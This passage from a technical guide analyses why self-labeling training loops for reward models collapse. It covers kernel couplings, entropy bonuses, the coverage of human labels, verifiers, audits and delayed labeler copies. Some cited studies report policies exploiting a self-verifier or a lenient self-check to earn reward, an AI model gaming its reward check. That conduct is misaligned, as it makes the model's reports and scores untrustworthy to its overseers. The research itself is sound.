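Suppose a linear reward model judges pairs by vote, where + means that the first response is better. It has two features. One is always 1, and its weight is a preference for whichever response comes first. The other is +2 when the first response is better written and −2 when the second is, and the two cases are equally common. If the model currently votes for the better-written response, the kernel entry is 1 + 4 = 5 for pairs with the same verdict and 1 − 4 = −3 for pairs with opposite verdicts, so the shared coupling is 1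 and the protective coupling is 4. At an initial confidence of 0.5, the log of the growth is 0.514 × ¼, or 0.13, and the loop is safe. If the quality feature were only ±0.2, the protective coupling would be 0.04 and the log of the growth would be 12.9, and the model would probably end up preferring the first response in every pair.

The protective coupling preserves whatever pattern the current verdicts follow. If they follow length instead of quality, it protects the preference for length.

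### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with true labels, the networks reached 82% to 92% accuracy. They then trained on their own majority votes, with three votes per problem.

The plain network had a strong shared direction. A second version subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the two halves swapped. Any change that moves all outputs equally cancels in this difference, so this version had almost no shared coupling. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable constant to the output, 335 of 336 runs collapsed if the coupling was at least as large as the average diagonal entry. This is good evidence that the shared direction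 causes the collapse, because Ding removed and restored it in the same network.

The plain network also reproduced the effect of dataset size. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems and all six did with 512 or more. The network contained normalization layers, so they don't prevent this kind of collapse.

Predicting the outcome in advance worked much less well. Ding ran the simulation on each initial network's kernel and logits and compared the predicted majority outcome with the real one for 154 combinations of network, setting and dataset size. They matched in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. In 43 of the 44 mismatches, the simulation predicted stability and the network collapsed.

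The predictions ranked the runs well by risk, mainly because they identified the networks without a shared direction. But one plain network started out so confident that the predicted growth was essentially zero, and 17 of its 42 runs still collapsed.

Part of the error comes from changes in the kernel. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 times the separate effect during the first pass through the data, while the shared coupling only halved. In another, the diagonal entries grew 28-fold in one pass. But the kernels of the plain networks changed little, so something else must explain why those networks collapsed more often than predicted. Ding suggests other shared directions and, in small datasets, an initial imbalance between the two answers as possible causes.

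### Why an entropy bonus stops one mode and not the next

One obvious remedy is to reward the policy for using both answers. Ding adds β × H to the training objective, where H is the entropy of the average answer in a batch. H is highest when the average probability of + is ½. While the answers are balanced, the bonus has no effect, so each problem can still sharpen. If a shared shift unbalances them, the bonus pushes back, and the growth rate of the shift becomes proportional to

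F′(a) − 4β[p(1 − p)]².

When the model is completely undecided on a problem, F′ is 1/8 and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the growth rate is zero at β = 1/2. A smaller bonus is enough for problems on which the model is more confident. In the simulations with up to 8,192 problems, no run with β of at least 1/2 collapsed, and accuracy stayed near 80%.

Seven of eight Transformer runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of the 24 runs with β of ½ or more did. Those 24 runs gave balanced, confident answers, but their accuracy was still at chance.

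This happened because a kernel has many modes, or patterns of change across all the examples. The modes are its eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues measure how strongly it amplifies each one. In the uniform mode, every problem moves towards the same answer. In another mode, half the problems might move towards + and half towards −, according to some feature unrelated to the task. The average answer stays at ½, so the bonus has no effect on this mode. In Ding's network, the uniform mode had an eigenvalue of 14,500 and the next had 5,100, compared with an average diagonal entry of 94. With the uniform mode blocked, the next one grew more slowly but still far faster than any single problem sharpened.

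The preference for length is such a mode in a reward model that compares pairs. If the longer response comes first in half the pairs, a model that always prefers the longer response picks the first and second responses equally often. The bonus would prevent a preference for the first response but not a preference for the longer one. It also pushes the model's predictions towards balance when the correct answers are unbalanced, for instance when a model labels responses good or bad and most of them are good.

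### Evidence from language models

Nobody has yet run Ding's test on a pretrained language model, but there are signs that such models have strong shared directions. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) compared the internal features of different texts in two models with about three billion parameters. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, compared with about 0 for unrelated directions. The inner products of these features make up one part of the kernel. When they are all positive, this part of an update raises the rewarded token more than any other token in every context. Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and their outputs less varied.

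*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind in a model that checks its own responses and eventually outputs "yes" for nearly all of them. One cause it gives is that the same weights generate and check the responses, so the reward can rise because the responses improve or because the checking becomes more lenient.

Gradients measured before training have also predicted how updates on some examples affect others in language models, though with rewards from a mechanical checker. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge programs. A verdict of "buggy" earned a reward only if it came with a valid counterexample, whereas "correct" earned a fixed reward without a check. From the average inner products of gradients within and between the two kinds of program, they calculated that the models would start calling correct programs buggy once the expected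 reward for "buggy" exceeded about 2.2 times that for "correct". At a ratio of 2, the models recognized correct programs about as often as before training, but at a ratio of 3, one recognized only 45% of them and the other 52%.

It is unclear how quickly kernels change in language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites earlier work in which the relative influence between examples stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning. This result is more encouraging than the changes in Ding's small networks.

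### How to measure the kernel

A developer can take these measurements before the first round, without any outside labels:

1. Choose the output that the loop reinforces, such as the margin of a pair or the log-odds of the leading answer.
2. Draw a few hundred examples from the pool. Ding used 384.
3. Compute the gradient of the output on each example, for all the weights that training will change, and take the inner products. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 384 full gradients fill about 6 terabytes at two bytes per number, but the inner products can be added up one layer at a time.
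4. If the labeler scores different inputs from those in the training examples, compute the eigenvalues of A. Redesign the labels if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.
5. For a loop that uses votes, compute the shared and protective couplings, and count the examples whose leading answer is below 79%. This limit applies to three votes and falls to between 71% and 73% for 16.
6. Look at several of the strongest modes, not just the uniform one. Sort the examples by their entries in each mode and see whether those at the two ends differ in length, format or topic.
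7. Take one small training step and compare the actual changes on other examples with the predicted ones. If they disagree, the step is too large or the optimizer changes the picture. Adam, for instance, rescales the step for each weight, which the plain kernel ignores.
8. Measure again during the first pass through the data. Once nearly all answers agree, the two couplings become equal and no longer provide a warning.

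These measurements are most useful for comparing designs. If one answer format halves the shared coupling and leaves the protective coupling unchanged, it is probably safer. High predicted growth is a good reason to use fewer problems, take more votes, or start with problems on which the model is already confident. Ding suggests the last of these but hasn't tested it.

A run may still be unsafe when its predicted growth is low, because nearly all of Ding's errors were underestimates. The kernel also contains no information about which answers are correct.

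## Tie the loop to outside labels and checks

People can supply only a limited number of the outside labels that keep a self-labeling loop from drifting, so a developer must decide how many to collect, which pairs people should label, and where a program or another model could check the pairs instead.

### Coverage matters more than the overall share

In a linear loop that uses exact scores as self-labels, the gain in any direction is the self-labels' share of the total pull, as the formula derived from the training loss shows. Suppose 1,000 pairs have human labels, 1,000 have self-labels, and every pair counts equally. One feature is the difference in factual errors between the two responses. It is 1 or −1 in every self-labeled pair but in only 50 of the human-labeled ones, and 0 in the rest. Human labels make up half the training data, but the human-labeled pairs have only a twentieth of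 the variance in this direction. With no penalty and no correlation with other features, the gain is

1,000 / (1,000 + 50) = 0.95.

At this gain, a deviation in the model's weight on factual errors takes 14 rounds to halve. If every human-labeled pair had differed by one factual error, a human share of about 5% would have given the same gain.

Counting each human label 20 times would lower the gain to 0.5 but add no information. The loop would only converge faster to the estimate that the 50 informative pairs support. If human ratings of the difference in quality scatter around the true values with a standard deviation of 1, that estimate has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 400 informative pairs, so people would have to rate 8,000 pairs like the existing ones or 400 chosen to be informative. Comparisons contain less information than ratings, so estimating a Bradley–Terry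 weight to within 0.05 takes about 1,600 informative comparisons between closely matched responses.

The number of informative outside labels determines how accurate the fixed point can be, and their training weight determines how firmly the loop holds to it. To keep the gain at or below 0.9, the outside labels need at least a ninth of the self-labels' pull in every direction that matters.

### Which pairs to send to people

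The gain formula leads to a procedure for choosing pairs:

1. Represent each pair by the difference between the two responses' features, for instance the activations in the model's last layer. Do this for the human-labeled pairs and the pool.
2. Compute the gain matrix and find the directions with the highest gains.
3. Read the pool pairs with the largest values in those directions and find out what they have in common, such as a language, a topic or a large difference in length.
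4. Choose the pair with the largest φᵀM⁻¹φ, where φ is the pair's features and M is the pull of the outside labels plus that of the penalty, wA + rI. This number measures how poorly the existing labels determine the pair's score gap. Add the chosen pair to M before choosing the next one, since otherwise the procedure selects many near-duplicates.
5. Draw some of the pairs, perhaps a fifth, at random from the pool. They can reveal problems that the features miss.
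6. Keep all human labels in the training data, and repeat the calculation after each round, because a neural network's features change.

In the example with factual errors, 100 more labels from the original source would add about five informative pairs and lower the gain only from 0.952 to 0.948. Labeling 100 informative pairs instead would lower it to 0.87.

A model can be very confident where no outside label constrains it, so low confidence is not a good substitute for this calculation. Correlated features can also hide a gap in coverage. If the longer response is the more accurate one in nearly every labeled pair, the labels can't separate length from accuracy. The poorly covered direction is then the difference between the two features, and the most useful pairs are those in which the shorter response is more accurate.

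### How much real data keeps retraining stable

Researchers have asked how much real data an image generator needs when it also trains on its own pictures. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) retrain a model each round on a fixed set of real examples plus λ times as many of its own samples. Without real data, variety can disappear. For example, if a normal distribution is fitted to 100 of its own samples each round, its expected standard deviation shrinks by about 0.25% per round, which leaves 8% of the original after 1,000 rounds.

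With real data, they prove that the loop converges to the best model of its kind if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the best model and the real data, α is the smallest curvature of the likelihood in any direction, and L limits how much that curvature varies between data points. If the model can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the theorem allows up to one synthetic example for every two real ones. Ferbach and colleagues later weakened the condition to λ < α/(2Lε), provided Lε is less than α. When Lε/α = 0.25, the first theorem allows up to 29% of the training data to be synthetic, and the second up to 67%.

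As ε approaches zero, the second theorem allows any share of synthetic data below 100%, and the gain becomes λ/(1 + λ), which equals that share. This matches the gain of 1 − w in the linear loop with equal coverage, where w is the weight on outside labels.

Both theorems assume unlimited samples and a starting model close to the best one. Their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Bertrand and colleagues also show that with limited samples, the model stays within some distance of the best one, and that this distance shrinks with more data per round. In their experiments on small pictures of objects, one image generator remained stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On faces, it was stable only with less than half as much synthetic data as real data.

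These results carry over well to a reward model if the self-labels are random draws from its predicted preferences and the human-labeled pairs come from the same distribution as the pool. Otherwise, the allowed shares can be misleading. Real pictures sampled from the whole distribution usually constrain the model in every direction, but human labels on one kind of prompt may not. Comparisons never constrain a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so α is zero in that direction and neither theorem applies. Hard labels also break the assumptions, because they are not samples from the model's predictions.

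### Replace old self-labels or keep them

A linear loop that keeps all its earlier data limits the random error to about 1.645 times that of the first model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also tests keeping earlier data on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The loss on real stories rose when each round's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. A purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. Image models trained on faces deteriorated even when the data accumulated, but much more slowly than when it was replaced.

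The proof assumes linear regression with more examples than parameters, the same inputs and batch size in every round, and independent label noise that averages zero. Reward labels can easily violate the last assumption, because a labeler often errs in a consistent direction.

Suppose every labeler's labels give length 1 point more weight than its own scores do. The table below shows how the excess weight on length changes in the same linear model. The last column assumes that each round's data are 10% outside labels and 90% new self-labels, with equal coverage.

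| Models trained | Replace all data | Keep all data | 10% outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

With accumulation, the nth batch moves the model by 1/n of a point, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Accumulation therefore bounds the effect of noise but not of a consistent bias. A fixed share of outside labels bounds the effect of bias too, although in this example accumulation does better for more than 12,000 rounds. A developer can combine the two by keeping old batches and adding new outside labels each round, but the mistakes in the old self-labels then stay in the data.

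### A filter can change where the loop converges

A verifier that accepts or rejects self-labels without providing better ones is an easier kind of outside information to obtain. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse this for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier has its own estimate of the correct parameters and accepts a labeled example if the label is close enough to the estimate's prediction. They prove that repeated retraining converges to the verifier's estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast retraining converges, but it still converges to the same estimate.

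Suppose the correct parameter is 1, the verifier's estimate is 1.2 and the model's estimate starts at 0.5. With enough data per round, the model's estimate improves until it reaches 1, then gets worse until it settles at 1.2. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a filter is accurate enough for a long run.

The verifier also has to be strict enough to reject the model's typical mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) measures the verification threshold relative to √(d/n), the scale of the first model's error when it has d parameters and n training examples. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, that scale is 0.1, so a verifier that tolerates errors of 1 would let most mistakes through.

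Feng et al. (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, used imperfect verifiers to prevent collapse in models that computed matrix eigenvalues and summarized news articles. They also found that a measurable proxy for the verifier's quality correlated strongly with the trained model's performance, so a developer can compare verifiers before starting the loop. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show that selection becomes biased when each verifier has seen only a small, unrepresentative part of the data.

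If a model filters its own labels, the verifier's estimate changes as the model changes. In the setting of Yi and colleagues, such a filter would remove equally large errors on both sides of the model's prediction. This would reduce noise but leave the average label unchanged, so it couldn't correct a bias.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse even without real data. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, repeatedly trained OLMo-2 language models on text the models had generated, with several kinds of prompts and filters. Simple recursive training improved neither their text prediction nor their performance on other tasks, whatever their size. The two results are compatible, because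 preventing deterioration is not the same as improving. Nakamura and colleagues attribute successful self-improvement to outside knowledge that people build into the training pipeline. Their experiments concern text generation, so they support this explanation for reward models only indirectly.

The kinds of check differ in what information they bring in and which mistakes they miss:

| Check | Information it adds | Mistakes that can pass |
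|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Which response people prefer | Mistakes that annotators share |
| Reference answer | The correct final answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Program tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Bugs that the tests don't trigger |
| Another model's verdict | What that model learned elsewhere | That model's biases |
| The model's own verdict | Any rules in the grading prompt | Mistakes the model also makes when grading |

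### When a model checks its own arithmetic

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. In a 2026 study of sharpening, He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A language model proposed an expression and then, given a second prompt, judged whether the expression followed the rules and reached the target.

The paper classifies this as an external reward, but the reward was the model's own verdict. The paper calls the self-verification score the proxy reward used in training, and reports that its accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy exploited the verifier. A mechanical scorer wouldn't have made such errors. One sentence in the setup seems to say that a mechanical scorer computed the reward, but that scorer seems to have measured the results, and to have supplied rewards only in a comparison run.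 The outside information consisted of the numbers, the target and the written rules.

Even so, self-verification worked much better than rewarding confidence. After the drop, the reward's accuracy recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%. It succeeded with both verification prompts that He and colleagues tried, but the base model succeeded with only one.

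Countdown is an unusually favourable case because its written rules fully define a correct answer and checking one takes only simple arithmetic. No such rules define a good letter of condolence, so judging one may be about as hard for a model as writing one. When a program can do the check, as in Countdown, it is a better choice than a model because a wrong sum will fail however persuasive the policy's output is.

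### Check the tasks as well as the answers

When a loop generates its own tasks, a bad task can make even an outside check unreliable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model in two roles. As proposer, it wrote short Python programs with inputs, and received a higher reward when their output was hard to predict. As solver, it predicted what the programs would print. A gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if the outputs matched.

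The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched the program's actual output or on the share of its 16 answers that agreed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny arithmetic language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy, as a range where they tried two versions of the proposer's reward.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Python | Arithmetic language |
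|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Actual output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Actual output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

When the gate was filtering tasks, agreement worked almost as well as the actual output as a reward, but every Python run collapsed once the gate was off. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the tasks matters more for stability than the choice of reward.

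Results in the arithmetic language limit this conclusion. Rewarding the actual output there kept accuracy near its starting level without a gate, although it brought no clear improvement. In Python, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on chance or on display details, so the actual output was no longer a reliable label. The gate is also an outside check, since it runs every program. The experiment therefore supports making sure that tasks have definite answers before rewarding anything, but not trusting agreement in general.

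Small leaks in the gate were hard to notice. Using agreement as the reward, Pu and colleagues let each failing program through with a fixed probability:

- At 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test programs hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%.
- At 20%, test accuracy was still 65.1%.
- At 40%, it was 0.4%, yet the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value.

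Opening the gate later didn't help either. Training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak gave 48.1% accuracy by step 500, compared with 68.6% under the strict gate. But late in training, the strict gate let fewer than 1% of the proposed programs into the pool, and progress stalled.

A developer usually can't check a preference pair by running a program, but can still reject pairs with truncated responses, missing attachments or prompts that don't contain enough information to choose between the responses. The choice of filter matters here too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that, for training language-model agents, keeping tasks where repeated attempts earned different rewards worked consistently better than filtering by the length or entropy of the model's reasoning. If every attempt earns the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal.

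### Human labels in a pipeline with millions of pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest public reward-model pipelines with outside checks. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million, and trained reward models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People made the final decision on the "gold" labels, with help from search engines, language models and code execution. A group of language models produced the "silver" labels by majority vote, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples in their prompts. Each round trained the reward model on silver labels and used the gold labels to pick the best version and find its mistakes.

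The pipeline used these mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, it retrieved up to eight similar unlabeled pairs. It retrieved up to four if the model was right but gave the correct response only a 60% chance, and only one at 90%. This is a practical way to improve coverage, but only near mistakes that the gold labels have already revealed. A subject with no gold labels produces no known mistakes, so choosing pairs by gain and at random is still useful.

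In the second stage, people labeled nothing. The remaining tens of millions of pairs came with labels from their original datasets, and Liu and colleagues had moved all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage. The second stage used two filters:

- If the best reward model agreed with a pair's original label, the pair stayed. If not, language models decided, again with human-labeled examples in their prompts.
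- A separate reward model, trained only on gold labels, had to agree with the original label, as did either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without further labeling.

At most about 4% of the final 26 million pairs can have had a human label, but human judgements also influenced the rest through the examples, the choice of model and the filter trained on gold data. The reward model's predictions mostly served to accept or reject labels from other sources. A wrong label can still get through if the reward model makes the same mistake.

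The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on these 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. In an earlier version, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model.

Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of human labels in the first round only. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and giving those models similar human-labeled examples added another 0.9. Filtering by people added 2.3. In a separate comparison, the way people worked made a large difference:

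| Human labeling method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Annotators also saw guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| Annotators also used search and other tools | 74.2 |

A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer, carefully checked labels than with many quick ones, especially if the checked pairs also fill gaps in coverage.

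### Correct self-labels with a small audit

Human labels on a random sample of the data can also correct a conclusion drawn from self-labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a general method for doing this, in 2023. It estimates the answer from the model's labels on all the data, then subtracts the average error measured on the human-labeled sample.

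Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response in a pool of 100,000 pairs. The reward model's labels favour it in 70% of them. People then label 1,000 randomly chosen pairs:

| | People prefer longer | People prefer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers longer | 560 | 140 |
| Model prefers shorter | 40 | 260 |

In this sample, the model favours the longer response in 700 pairs and people favour it in 600, so the model's rate is 10 points too high. The corrected estimate for the pool is 70% − 10% = 60%.

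The uncertainty now depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. The error is +1 in 140 of the 1,000 audited pairs, −1 in 40 and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17. Dividing this by 1,000, adding a small term for the sampling of the pool and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-labels only | 70% | ±0.3 points |
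| 1,000 human labels only | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Self-labels corrected by the audit | 60% | ±2.6 points |

The self-labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong answer. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 1,400 human labels. If the model and people had disagreed on only 50 pairs, 40 in one direction and 10 in the other, the corrected estimate would have been as precise as one from about 4,700. When the model labels poorly, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight. With a weight of two thirds in this example, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,600 human labels.

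The audited pairs have to be a random sample. If the developer was more likely to choose some kinds of pair, each audited pair needs a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. Weighting can't make up for pairs that had no chance of selection, which is another reason to choose some pairs for human labeling at random.

The same correction works for training. The developer computes the loss on self-labels for the whole pool and then adds the average difference, over the audited pairs, between the loss with the human label and the loss with the self-label. In the linear loop with one parameter and no penalty, the gain becomes

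1 − (variance of the feature in the audited pairs / its variance in the pool).

In a random audit, the audited pairs have nearly the same variance as the pool, so the gain is close to zero and one round removes almost all of the labeler's consistent error. If the audited pairs have only a twentieth of the pool's variance, the gain is 0.95. If they have more than twice the pool's variance, the gain is below −1 and the loop diverges, so a developer who picks unusual pairs has to apply the selection weights here too. Repeating the correction with the same audit brings the model to the fit it would get from the audited human labels alone, so later rounds need newly audited pairs to add information.

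## Use frozen, delayed or independent copies as the labeler

Besides adding outside labels, a developer can choose which copy of the model supplies the self-labels. The labeler can be the newest model, a copy frozen at the start, a copy replaced at intervals, or a running average of recent models. In reinforcement learning, a delayed copy is called a target network, and deep Q-networks have used one since the 2010s. A delayed copy requires little more than a second set of weights. It stabilizes some loops but only slows the failure of others.

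### What averaging does to the gain

Suppose each round trains a new model fully on the labeler's predictions, and the labeler then moves a fraction τ of the way towards the new model. If a round without averaging would multiply a deviation d by g, the labeler's deviation becomes (1 − τ)d + τgd. The gain is therefore

1 − τ(1 − g).

| Gain without averaging | Gain at rate 0.5 | Gain at rate 0.05 |
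|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.89 |

Averaging leaves a gain of 1.1 above 1 at every rate. At a rate of 0.05, a deviation doubles in about 139 rounds instead of the 7 it takes without averaging, so a developer could mistake the loop for a stable one. With a gain of −1.2, the new model overshoots the fixed point, and averaging brings the labeler back towards it. Averaging also helps when a round rotates a deviation among several parameters. If a round turns the deviation by 90 degrees and lengthens it by 10%, moving the labeler halfway towards the new model shrinks the deviation by about a quarter.

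Averaging the old and new models doesn't change the fixed points, because if a round leaves the model as it was, the average is that same model.

Averaging reduces random error. With a gain of 0.9 and a rate of 0.05, the labeler's typical error settles at half the single-round error, compared with 2.3 times the single-round error without averaging. But a deviation takes about 138 rounds to halve instead of 7. If the gain is exactly 1, the labeler still follows a random walk, with steps a twentieth as large.

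Suppose the developer instead copies the model into the labeler at intervals, and training fits the frozen labels completely before each copy. Further rounds after that fit change nothing until the next copy, and each copy multiplies the deviation by the original gain. With a copy every 50 rounds, a gain of 1.1 doubles a deviation in about 364 rounds, and a gain of −1.2 is still unstable. A labeler that is never updated prevents growth, because the deviation changes from d to gd once and then stays there. But the developer gives up any improvement that later labelers might have brought.

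### Why a long fit can succeed where single steps fail

In practice, training proceeds in gradient steps and may replace the labeler with a new copy of the model long before the model has finished fitting its targets. The number of steps between copies can then determine whether the loop is stable, as long as the model has enough parameters to match its targets.

The reward model that learns to score a summary as highly as the full answer gives w points per cited source. The summary cites one source and the full answer cites two. A second parameter, u, is added to the scores of full answers only, so the summary scores w and the full answer scores 2w + u. Half the training examples are summaries labeled with the full answer's score, and half are full answers labeled with their own score.

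If w is 1 and u is 0, the summary scores 1 and the full answer scores 2. A frozen labeler gives both texts a target of 2. Fitting these targets exactly gives w = 2 and u = −2, and the next round changes nothing. If the labeler is always the current model, the full answer's target equals its score, so its error is zero and u never moves. Training then reduces only the summary's error by raising w, but this raises the summary's target twice as fast as its score, so both texts' scores grow without limit.

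The table shows how the gap between the two scores changes with each copy, at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Gradient steps between copies | Factor applied to the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.10 |
| 22 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| Complete fit | 0 |

Training quickly raises both scores but takes much longer to lower u enough to bring the full answer's score back down. With fewer than 22 steps between copies, the developer copies the model before u has fallen far enough. Without u, no copying interval would help, because even a complete fit would multiply both scores by 1.2.

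*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives general conditions in terms of two matrices. H is the curvature of the training loss, which measures how tightly the data constrain the model to fit its targets. J measures how strongly the update responds to a change in the labeler. Repeatedly fitting the model to completion is a contraction if the norm of H⁻¹J is always below 1. Single small steps are stable if J − H has only negative eigenvalues. The two conditions are the same with one parameter and a positive gain, but they can differ with several parameters. The summary example narrowly fails the first condition because nothing fixes the common level of the two scores. The scores become equal, but the level they settle at depends on the training run.

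Fellows and colleagues also prove that if the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps between copies stays fixed, delayed TD learning is unstable whenever ordinary TD learning is. In the summary example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 move the model about as far as one step at 0.1, and the gap grows by 4% with each copy. A developer who lowers the learning rate during a run should therefore copy less often. Fellows and colleagues prove that training can converge even for nonlinear models on off-policy data, given a learning rate that doesn't shrink to zero, suitable regularization and a well-chosen interval between copies.

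For linear models, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove convergence with an averaged labeler under three main conditions:

- The labeler moves much more slowly than the model, so the model can nearly complete its fit.
- Training includes a ridge penalty, and the features are small relative to the square root of that penalty.
- Two limits on the size of the parameters keep the labeler's movements small. In practice, training rarely reaches them.

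A one-parameter model shows why the features have to be small. Let f be the root-mean-square size of the feature where the model trains, f′ its size where the labeler predicts, r the penalty and γ the discount. The gain of a complete fit is at most γff′/(f² + r). Since f/(f² + r) is at most 1/(2√r), the gain is below 1 whenever f′ is below 2√r/γ.

So the penalty produces the contraction, while the delay gives the model time to fit. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can meet the condition by scaling the features down. But halving every feature has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty, which moves the fixed point. The error at the fixed point still has a finite bound, whereas Kolter's example shows that ordinary TD learning on off-policy data has no such bound.

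A loop that fits the labeler's exact scores on the same inputs the labeler scored doesn't need this protection, because its gain never exceeds 1. In majority-vote loops, the gain is positive and can exceed 1, so averaging can only slow them down.

### Fixed votes and slowly moving votes

The three-vote loop takes eight rounds to turn a 55% preference into one above 99%. If the labeler moves only 5% of the way towards the new model each round, the loop takes about 155 rounds. A wrong majority grows just as slowly, so the delay postpones the error but doesn't correct it.

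Shafayat and colleagues tested a frozen labeler. They had the original model vote on the training questions, stored the majority answers, and used them as fixed labels for training. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as when the votes were updated during training. A likely reason for the stability is that the original model's majority answers differ between questions, so a policy that answers "1" to everything no longer earns full reward.

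Stored votes also preserve every wrong majority answer. Updating the votes during training can correct some of these errors, but it had no clear advantage in Shafayat and colleagues' direct comparison.

An averaged labeler is a compromise between the two. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, compared votes by the current model with votes by a slowly averaged copy, a method called Co-Reward. A response's reward depends on which other responses are in its group, so the same correct response can earn 1 in one group and 0 in another. To make either kind of vote less random, they also tested forming up to 10,000 different groups from a pool of sampled responses and averaging the results. All methods drew 32 responses per question. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

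| Base model | Current model, one vote | Averaged copy, one vote | Current model, many groups | Averaged copy, many groups | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.4% | 18.4% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 30.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.5% | 34.9% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 24.2% | 25.2% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

Using an averaged copy added at most 0.7 points to ordinary voting, while averaging over groups added 1.7 to 3.1. The averaged copy also didn't make results more repeatable. Over five runs with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores on a benchmark typically varied by 0.76 points with the averaged copy and 0.69 with the current model.

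The comparison provides little evidence about late collapse, the main reason to delay a labeler. Each run made only one pass through the training data, and Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on validation problems with known answers, so a collapse after that checkpoint would not have affected the run's score.

### When the labeler sees the solution

Experiments disagree much more sharply about on-policy self-distillation, in which a language model writes a response to a problem and a second copy of the model acts as the labeler. The second copy sees the same response along with extra information, often a verified solution, so this isn't a closed loop. It gives a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards those of the second.

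In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on chemistry questions with different schedules for updating the labeler. The labeler was also given feedback on the model's attempts.

| Labeler | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copied every step | run stopped early | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5% | – |
| Copied every 10 steps | 66.9% | – |
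| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Averaged, rate 0.04 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Never copied | 69.7% | – |
| Copied only after passing checks | – | 80.6% |

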